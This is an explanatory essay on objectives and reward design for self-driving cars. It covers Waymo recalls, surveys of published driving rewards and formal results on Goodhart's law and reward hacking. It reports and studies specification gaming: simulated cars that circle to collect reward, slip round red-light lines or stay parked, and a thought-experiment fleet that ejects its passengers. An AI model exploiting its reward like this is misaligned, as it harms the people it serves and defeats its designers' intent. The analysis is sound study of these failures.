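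### Telling the causes apart

A car with a bad objective and a car with a bad map can look identical to a bystander. An engineer with the car's logs can tell them apart much more easily, as long as the logs record the candidate movements and their scores as well as the sensor data.

The engineer first checks whether the strange movement got the best score. If a sensible movement scored better but the car did something else, the fault lies after the scoring, perhaps in the control software. If the strange movement did score best, the engineer compares the car's model of the road with the camera recordings, corrects any mistakes and runs the planner again. If the planner now chooses a sensible movement, the problem was in the car's map, perception or prediction; if it makes the same choice, the problem is in the score. The engineer should also check which movements the planner had to choose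 from, since a rule may already have removed a better one.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Change to test in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| With accurate information, the strange movement still scores best | Wrong objective | New weights or priorities |
| The strange movement scores best only because of a mistake about the road | Wrong map, perception or prediction | Corrected information |
| A rule removed every movement that would have got the car going | Hard rule with no acceptable move | An exception, or a large cost in place of the ban |
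| The car was waiting for an answer or an instruction that did not come | Missing fallback | A time limit and a safe default |

Hawke and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with a car that runs a red light. It may do so because bad weather hid the light, or because it detected the light but assigned it to a different lane. An end-to-end system may have no list of objects that engineers can check for the mistake, so they have to alter the recorded scene, for instance by making the light clearer, and see whether the network's choice changes.

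### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo gave its explanation to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

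Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

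Some invented numbers show how a change in prediction can have this effect. Suppose a waiting car estimates a probability *p* that it is in the bus's way. The penalty for waiting is 50*p*, and the penalty for driving past the stop arm is 20, so the car waits as long as *p* is below 0.4. If the old software usually estimated *p* at 0.1, the penalty for waiting was 5 and the car stayed, but if the new software estimates it at 0.6, the penalty is 30 and the car leaves.

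Going back to the old prediction method would stop the cars leaving, but only until something else pushed *p* above 0.4. Raising the penalty for passing the stop arm to 1,000 would keep them in place whatever *p* was, because the penalty for waiting can never exceed 50. Waymo made the second kind of repair. According to the report, the new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus.

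So the ranking was already faulty before September, but no one had noticed. The features for getting out of the way were already in the software, and Waymo saw this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. The imaginary planner had the same hidden fault, since it avoided the ambulance road only because of its left turns.

In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped school buses, and Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, had separately reported 19 incidents to the regulator, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The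 two counts could differ because the police do not see every incident and some of the 19 may have had other causes.

### Water and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Its perception had worked at least partly, so the main fault was in how the car responded. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads.

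A planner could arrive at this by wrongly weighing the danger of stopping in fast traffic against the danger of the water. It could also happen if nobody had given the car a procedure for stopping at a flood on that kind of road. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduces the danger but doesn't change how a car responds when it reaches water.

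The freeway incidents were more mixed. In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, which Waymo attributed to a failure to recognise the signs. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that these cars had wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A car could do both, for example by swerving away from a slow lorry into a lane it took to be open.

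In ABC7 News' *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, one passenger described a closure he thought was impossible to miss: "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones." He said the car went through the cones and sped up. But what was obvious to a passenger is weak evidence of what the software detected, which could be determined only from the logs.

Waymo's June update addressed both explanations. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) that Waymo counted eight more incursions between 1 October and 6 November. It updated the software again on 6 November, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. California banned the company from its freeways. According to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important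 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), another Waymo had tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of them. It filed a second recall at the same time because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

A single wrong weight would probably have been easier to fix, so the repeated failures suggest that recognition was still unreliable or that a ranking suited to one kind of closure did not suit another. Waymo has not published enough to show which explanation is right.

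### Cars that would not move

Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she had often been stuck behind a stalled self-driving car in San Francisco. Its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects, so it had stopped for "something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind".

Sadigh named no company and gave no dates, and her description fits several causes. The perception software may have mistaken the bag for something solid. It may have identified the bag correctly, but a hard rule against touching any moving object left the car with no permitted way forward. Or the score may have given so much weight to avoiding contact that waiting always scored highest. Sadigh's own point about objectives was that people say they want "collision avoidance" from a self-driving car, but an objective that gives this too much weight makes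 the car drive slowly and brake so often that its passengers feel sick.

Hard rules can also contradict each other. A Waymo manager named Ludwick gave an example in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Drivers should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. A car that treated both rules as absolute would have no acceptable move behind a parked delivery lorry. Human drivers go round the lorry, and Ludwick said Waymos now do too.

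Designers can let a car cross the line to pass a stopped lorry by replacing the ban with a large penalty. If the penalty is 30 for crossing the line and 10 a minute for blocking the road, a car that expects the lorry to stay for more than three minutes will go round it. But a car that can break a rule to pass a delivery lorry may also break it when it shouldn't. The school-bus fault came from a feature meant to keep cars from obstructing others.

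The clearest failure of a fallback came on 20 December 2025 (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025), when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a reasonable rule, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

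A backlog like this can grow quickly, even when each request is sensible for the car that makes it. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next one to ask will wait six minutes. An outside commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if the system treats every car as independent. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

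### How far the incidents support the argument

The school-bus recall is good evidence that a car can be capable of doing the right thing and still prioritize something else. The cars could detect the buses and stop for them, but they drove away because of a priority their designers had not intended. The flood is probably a second example, and the freeway incidents may be partly of this kind. The power cut was an ordinary failure of a support system. The circling cars should not be treated as evidence either way until someone publishes a cause.

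Even the school-bus case is milder than the boat race. The car made a bad trade-off between two reasonable goals, whereas the boat found a loophole and exploited it for as long as possible. Waymo also told NHTSA that the car's sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians remained fully functional as it passed the bus. A real car's software has many separate safeguards, so a mistake in one priority does not usually push everything else to an extreme, as it can in a planner that considers only travel time.

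Strange routes also attract far more attention than normal ones. By 2026 Waymo was providing over 500,000 trips a week, and by its own comparison, reported in The Wall Street Journal, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That suggests the cars rank movements well when it comes to avoiding crashes, but crash statistics don't cover blocked streets or laps of a car park. New situations also keep arising. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities meeting events that they have "no script to handle".

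Once Waymo's engineers had found the school-bus fault, they could easily identify the right ranking because it was already in traffic law. There is no equally simple rule for how much water on a 40 mph road should make a car stop, and two weeks after the flood Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

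## What goes wrong when a driving reward is written by hand?

Robotaxi companies rarely disclose how their planners score a movement, but researchers who train simulated cars by reinforcement learning usually publish at least the main terms of their rewards. Readers can work out from these which kinds of driving a reward favours, without training a car on it. Of the nine published rewards that one team could compare, seven give a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash than to leaving the car parked.

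### A reward that leaves out the passengers

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a company that has built a reasonably safe self-driving car. It puts millions of these cars on the road and uses reinforcement learning to improve their driving. The reward is *a* × safety + *b* × usefulness + *c* × comfort, where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights and the three terms are:

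- **Safety:** −1 if an accident happens and 0 otherwise.
- **Usefulness:** the average of −max(*L* − *v*, 0), where *v* is the car's speed and *L* is the legal speed. A car loses points whenever it drives below the limit.
- **Comfort:** minus the average size of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A smooth ride has little jerk.

The paper assumes that the designers have balanced the weights well. After a while, all the cars stop. Their confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive away along the highway at exactly the speed limit.

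Each of the three terms is at most zero, and the empty fleet scores zero or nearly zero on all of them because it has no accidents, never falls below the legal speed, and drives steadily, with almost no jerk.

A car that carries passengers cannot score as well, because it has to stop for them. If the limit is 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the car spends one minute of a ten-minute trip standing at the kerb, it is 15 metres per second too slow for a tenth of the trip. Its usefulness score is then −1.5, even if it drives at the limit the rest of the time. Braking and pulling away also add jerk. Getting rid of the passengers also takes a stop, but only one. If that stop lasts two minutes, the car makes up the loss by skipping two ordinary one-minute stops.

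The usefulness term has a second gap. It is zero at any speed above the limit, so a car doing 30 metres per second on this road scores as well as one doing 15, unless it has an accident.

Designers could prevent the empty fleet by adding a reward term for carrying passengers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a strong enough optimiser would find another gap in the reward, however many obvious terms the designers added, but a thought experiment cannot establish that. Theirs also assumes that the cars control their own door locks and that the company lets the experiment run, even though they accept that any human observer would see that the outcome was wrong. They use the story to introduce "strategic" misalignment, in which a system changes the world in the course of raising its reward, as opposed to "agnostic" side effects that emerge later.

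### Going round in circles

The boat in CoastRunners could score by circling because its targets kept reappearing. A reward for progress can create the same problem even without reappearing targets. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose the cyclist earns one point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres and the goal lies outside the circle, it gets 60 metres closer on the way in and earns 60 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points, which the circling cyclist passes on its seventeenth lap.

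Taking away a point for each metre of retreat would make every lap worth zero. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general method in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. For the cyclist it could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

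*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 1 and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero around any loop.

With γ below 1, the extra reward over a single lap may not sum to exactly zero, but the intermediate terms still cancel over a whole run. After *n* steps the discounted total is γ^*n*Φ(end) − Φ(start). As the run gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The extra reward therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

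Runs that end early need more care. Suppose γ = 1 and the cyclist starts one kilometre from the goal but crashes halfway. It keeps 500 points of extra reward, while a cyclist that arrives keeps 1,000. Designers can remove this difference by setting the potential to zero wherever a run can end, which gives both cyclists 1,000 points. The true reward then has to distinguish arriving from crashing, because the shaping no longer does.

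Krakovna's list of specification gaming cases includes a simulated self-driving car that learned to spin in circles after its designers rewarded it for speed. A reward equal to speed is enough to explain this, because it ignores direction. A car circling at 10 metres per second earns as much each second as one driving to its destination at the same speed. The circling car also never meets a junction or a queue that would slow it down.

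A better reward would count only the part of the car's velocity that points along the road, *v* cos α, where α is the angle between the car's heading and the road. Over a full circle the cosine averages zero, so spinning earns nothing. But if the designers count negative values as zero, as the cyclist's trainers in effect did, the average rises to 1/π, and the spinning car earns about a third of the full reward without making any progress along the road.

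### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in 19 publications. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. For ten, they tried to reconstruct the whole task, mostly by writing to the authors. They then applied eight "sanity checks".

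| Fault | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, and nothing guarantees that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used shaping and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 examined closely gave a guarantee |
| Wrong order of preference | People agree that one trip is better, but the other scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores better than staying parked even when the risk of a crash is unacceptable | 9 of 9 |
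| Learnable loophole | A trained car can score more by driving badly | No catastrophic case; 1 milder one |
| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count |
| Redundant attribute | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
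| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a run | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat the first four as faults in a reward and the last four as warnings that it may have one.

Typical shaping terms rewarded a car for staying in the middle of its lane, overtaking, or steering straight. One paper's reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. In a milder case, Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a car in a racing game for keeping to the centre of the track, and reported that this was part of the reason it did not find the best racing line.

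Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Fuel cost is a real outcome, though a term for it could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. If fuel is weighted correctly against collisions, the car will use the extra fuel whenever a collision is likely. Lane-centring has no correct weight in this sense, because people want it only as a means to safe and orderly driving.

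Leaving attributes out of the reward leads to problems like the violent acceleration described earlier. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs has a redundant attribute, because it counts the damage to the car twice.

Trial and error probably explains why the survey found no spinning cars. A designer who saw one would change the reward and train again. But the new reward may work only with the algorithm, training time and roads that the designer tried.

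Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement. The rewards also came from research projects, mostly in simulators, and one was for a video game. They are good evidence of how experts write a driving reward when they aren't given one, but we can learn little from them about the cars that companies put on the road.

### Is a crash worse than staying parked?

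For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed everyone affected would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those, the car that crashed scored higher.

One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward gives one point for each metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it scores collision damage from 0 to 1 and multiplies the score by 0.00002, so even the worst possible damage cancels less than a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway has about 500 points, while a parked car has none. In another of the seven, from 2019, a car can earn up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second and loses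 10 for a collision, so it can make up the loss in a fifth of a second.

Cars trained on these rewards still have a reason to avoid crashing. A crash ends the run, so a CARLA car that crashes halfway loses the 500 points it could have earned on the rest of the trip. The fault matters when the choice is between risking a crash and not driving at all, as in thick fog.

The third check measures how much risk a reward allows. Let *G* be the total score of a trip and *p* the probability of completing it without a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

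*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. If *p* is the chance of success, the average score for driving is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which equals the score for staying parked when *p* = 0.5. A car that maximises its average score will therefore set out whenever its chance of crashing is below 50 per cent.

Suppose the owner would tolerate only one crash in 50,000 trips. The 49,999 successful trips earn 4,999,900 points, so the crash penalty must subtract the same amount, close to 5 million, for the total to be zero.

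To convert this to a distance, Knox and colleagues multiply the length of a trip by *p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5, where the 0.5 stands for the half-trip before the crash. If trips are 10 km long, a penalty of −100 allows a crash every 15 km, and a penalty near −5 million allows one about every 500,000 km. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to a figure quoted in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). So a penalty of 5 million is not excessive when success is worth 100, since it would still allow crashes more often than that.

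Only two of the nine rewards scored the crash below the parked car. One, by Isele and colleagues (2018), was for crossing road junctions. It gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so a car that waited until the 20-second time limit lost 1 point. If we ignore the small time penalty for crossing, going and waiting score the same when −1 = *p* − 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of getting across safely. This gives *p* = 9/11, so to maximise its reward the car should go if its chance of a collision is below about 18 per cent.

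When something blocked the car's view, the time limit was 60 seconds. Waiting then lost the car 3 points, and the same calculation gives a tolerable collision risk of 36 per cent. Under this reward, the longer time limit therefore made twice the risk worth taking at junctions where the car could see less, which would be easy to miss without doing the calculation.

None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even under the strictest one, driving was still worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the ordinary rate at that age by 37. They also had to assume some trip lengths, and they left out discounting. But these assumptions would have to be enormously wrong for the rewards to be acceptable on a real road.

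### Why designers keep the penalty small

A realistic crash penalty makes it hard for a car to learn to drive. An untrained car crashes on most trips, so driving scores very badly at first. With the penalty of nearly 5 million points, even a car that has improved to one crash in 1,000 trips averages −4,900 points a trip, while a parked car averages 0. The learning algorithm is therefore likely to settle on staying parked, and a parked car gets no experience that could improve its driving.

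The rewards also become a poor measure of safety as the car approaches the target of one crash in 50,000 trips. At that crash rate, the true average reward is 0 points a trip. Yet about four out of five batches of 10,000 trips will contain no crash and average 100 points a trip, as if the driving were perfect. A batch with one crash will average −400. The algorithm therefore needs a huge number of trips to distinguish a small improvement in safety from luck.

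To get round this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. In the second case, the small penalty is a temporary training aid, and the car ends up training on the reward the designers mean. Among the papers they examined closely, they found eight that used shaping, and none of the eight described this separation between the true reward and the training aid.

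They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers can add the terms without inventing weights. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, lost time or prison, and it imposes costs on other people.

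### What has changed since 2021

Newer rewards avoid some of these faults, and researchers now test them on far more simulated driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) began by retraining Roach, a popular planner whose reward resembles one of the ten that Knox and colleagues reconstructed. Roach's reward uses hand-written rules to calculate a target speed at every moment, and the car earns more the closer it drives to that speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward.

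Some cars learned to wait at green lights as well. Suppose a light is red for 60 seconds and green for 10, and the car gets one point for each second it matches the target speed, which is zero at a red light. A car that never moves earns 60 of the 70 points available in each cycle, with no risk of driving into anything. In many training runs the cars eventually learned to go on green, but after training they still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red one.

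Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on progress along the route. At each step the reward is

*r* = *RC* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) − *T*,

where *RC* is the percentage of the route that the car has just completed. Each factor *p* is normally 1 but falls towards 0 if the car speeds, strays from its lane or drives uncomfortably. A serious infraction ends the run, and *T* is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation. The car can collect at most 100 points for a route, so it gains nothing by going round in circles or waiting at a light.

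This reward also worked better when the algorithm learned from larger batches of experience. Jaeger and colleagues scored driving out of 100, combining route completion with penalties for infractions. When they raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024, cars trained on the new reward improved from 21 to 38, while those trained on Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 and, on many routes, got stuck in a policy of not driving. With 300 million training samples and further changes, the new planner, CaRL, reached 64. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about the hazards on the route.

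CaRL's reward would still fail Knox and colleagues' second check. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points for progress and loses 1, leaving 49, while a parked car has none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately chose a small *T* so that the penalty would not discourage cars from starting to drive early in training. The small penalty did not produce reckless driving by the standards of the field. On the benchmark's measure of collisions with pedestrians, CaRL scored 0.01 and Roach 0.45. Losing the points for the rest of the route was evidently enough to deter most crashes.

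Measuring progress as a share of the route has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues had already pointed out. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward again for another simulator, nuPlan, where every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing, a car had no more progress to lose by crashing. The researchers found that cars drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions, so they added a small bonus for every moment that a car survived.

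Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple kept a reward with many terms but varied the weights. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, a single neural network controls all the road users and learns from their encounters with each other, a method called self-play. The reward's nine terms cover things such as reaching goals, collisions, comfort and red lights. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights, which the network receives as input.

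Engineers can choose the weights after training. If they lower the weight for red lights, the same network becomes more likely to run them. These weights play the same part as *w* in the airport example, and they let engineers change the ranking in a learned system while keeping its driving skill. With weights that put safety first, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but only in simulation, where the network did not have to interpret camera images.

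The GIGAFLOW team also had to deal with discounting, which can make running a red light worth more than waiting. Suppose the rewards beyond the light are worth 10 points and lose 1 per cent of their value for each second of delay. A car that waits 10 seconds loses about 1 point, and one that waits a minute loses about 4.5. A 2-point penalty for running the light would then be enough to make the car wait 10 seconds, but not a minute. The team limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, and found that the cars still waited at longer ones in benchmark tests.

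Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system on real roads. Their reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and a run has up to eight. At the highest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second costs 2 points. If we ignore the smaller terms, a car that reaches four waypoints and then crashes scores −1, below a parked car's 0, so the reward passes the second check. But a full run earns 2 points, so driving scores better on average than staying parked whenever the risk of such a crash is below two in three.

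Some of their cars also learned to run red lights without being penalised. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises a car for crossing it. These cars swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the junction on red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their models and attributed about 16 per cent to this manoeuvre.

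The other 84 per cent or so probably arose because training and the benchmark defined running a red light differently. In training, a car could not be penalised once it had cleared the line, but the benchmark also counted a violation if the light turned red before the car was fully inside the junction. To close the loophole, Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. They do not know why GIGAFLOW's cars ran so few red lights, since its lights and penalties seem to have worked in much the same way.

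The team did not penalise cars for failing to stop at stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common there. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars seemed to avoid each other without using the lines. In 63 staged encounters with another car there were no collisions, and hiding the lines changed who gave way only once.

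Sisask and colleagues would like to reward cars for giving way properly, but they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has done so. They suggest adding recorded human driving to self-play, an approach tested in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). For cars trained on 100 maps, 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate of at-fault collisions in one test from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent. Three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent.

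## When does optimising a proxy make the true outcome worse?

Researchers found the faults in published driving rewards one at a time, by watching a car exploit them or by calculation. Theorists have proved more generally that almost any imperfect reward ranks some worse behaviour above a better one. Whether a system actually behaves worse depends largely on how hard it optimises and how far it moves from behaviour people already trust.

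### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, whose scores become less accurate measures of an ability as developers tune their systems to the test.

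Optimising a measure can make the true outcome worse even if the measure is almost always right. Suppose the true quality of routes is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a planner's score normally equals that quality. A fault in the scoring gives one route in 1,000 a score of 100, regardless of its quality. The planner takes the route with the highest score.

| Routes compared | Chance that the planner picks a faulty score | Average true quality of its choice |
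|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.0 |

A wider search helps at first because the planner finds better routes. After that, it mostly finds routes that score well because of the fault. With 10,000 routes to compare, the planner does no better than a random choice, although its average score has risen from about 10 to 100.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) generalises this by comparing how often extremely good options and extreme errors occur (the tails of their distributions). If extremely good options are more common, harder optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

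### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies, where *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) are the average returns of a policy π under each. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*, and designers can raise the proxy return as far as they like without lowering the true return. Seven of the driving rewards in the previous section are hackable because they score crashing halfway through a trip higher than staying parked.

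Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms and at most gives up the kitchen, so it never leaves the owner worse off. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

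The two-room proxy is safe because the robot has only eight plans to choose from. Suppose instead that the robot can clean each room with any probability, and starts at 0.5 for all three. The proxy averages 1 point and the true reward 1.5. If the robot raises the attic's probability to 0.6 and cuts the kitchen's to 0.3, the proxy rises to 1.1 and the true reward falls to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Across all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping, for example, produces an equivalent reward.

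The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. To calculate it, we multiply the reward for each action in each situation by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, counting later times for less, and add up the results. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function determines the direction in which the return rises at a constant rate.

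Suppose policies are points on a flat map, where the true reward rises to the north and the proxy rises to the north-east. A step east and slightly south raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is room to move a little in every direction, a step with this effect exists whenever the two directions differ, even by a small angle, and neither reward is flat.

Designers can't avoid the problem just by considering only good policies. The theorem still applies to the set of policies whose return is within some small margin of the best, because that set leaves room for the policy to vary. It also applies to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation, with a little randomness for exploration.

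A finite list of policies is different because there are gaps between the policies' visit counts. A designer can start from the true reward and gradually change its direction until two policies tie, stopping before any pair swaps order. The resulting proxy is unhackable, but neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, a proxy can only rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or score them all the same.

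The result for finite lists shows that some safe proxy exists, but it gives no reason to think that the one a designer has written is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows something much narrower, that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected proxy. This guarantee doesn't cover other policies, but it covers the comparison a designer most needs before replacing one of the two with the other.

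A correct reward can lead to the same problem if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, under the same broad conditions, any two different models of an environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It then examines how large the disagreement can be.

Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator's probabilities for the next step are off by at most 1 percentage point. Then the simulated difference between two policies' total points is within 1 point of the real difference, as long as the planner looks no more than about 11 steps ahead. Making the simulator 100 times more accurate extends this limit only to about 101 steps. A small error therefore matters much more when a system plans far ahead.

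### Leaving out what people value

Hackability concerns only how two policies are ranked, so it doesn't measure the size of the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how bad the result can get when a proxy omits things that people value. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine receives a proxy that counts only some of these attributes and keeps raising it for as long as it can.

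Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four numbers, which measure ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and the quality of engagement.

The table shows one possible course under these rules. I assume that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

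| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy works well up to the middle stage, by which point revenue and engagement have each risen by 4 points while diversity and well-being have each fallen by 2. After that, the trade-off gets steadily worse, and the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy comes with a 2-point loss in the things it leaves out. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watched only the proxy would not see these losses.

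Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could trade a little of it for an attribute the proxy includes. The outcome can still be much better than the starting point. A neglected system that started with 1, 1, 2 and 2, a total of 6, would also end at 14.14.

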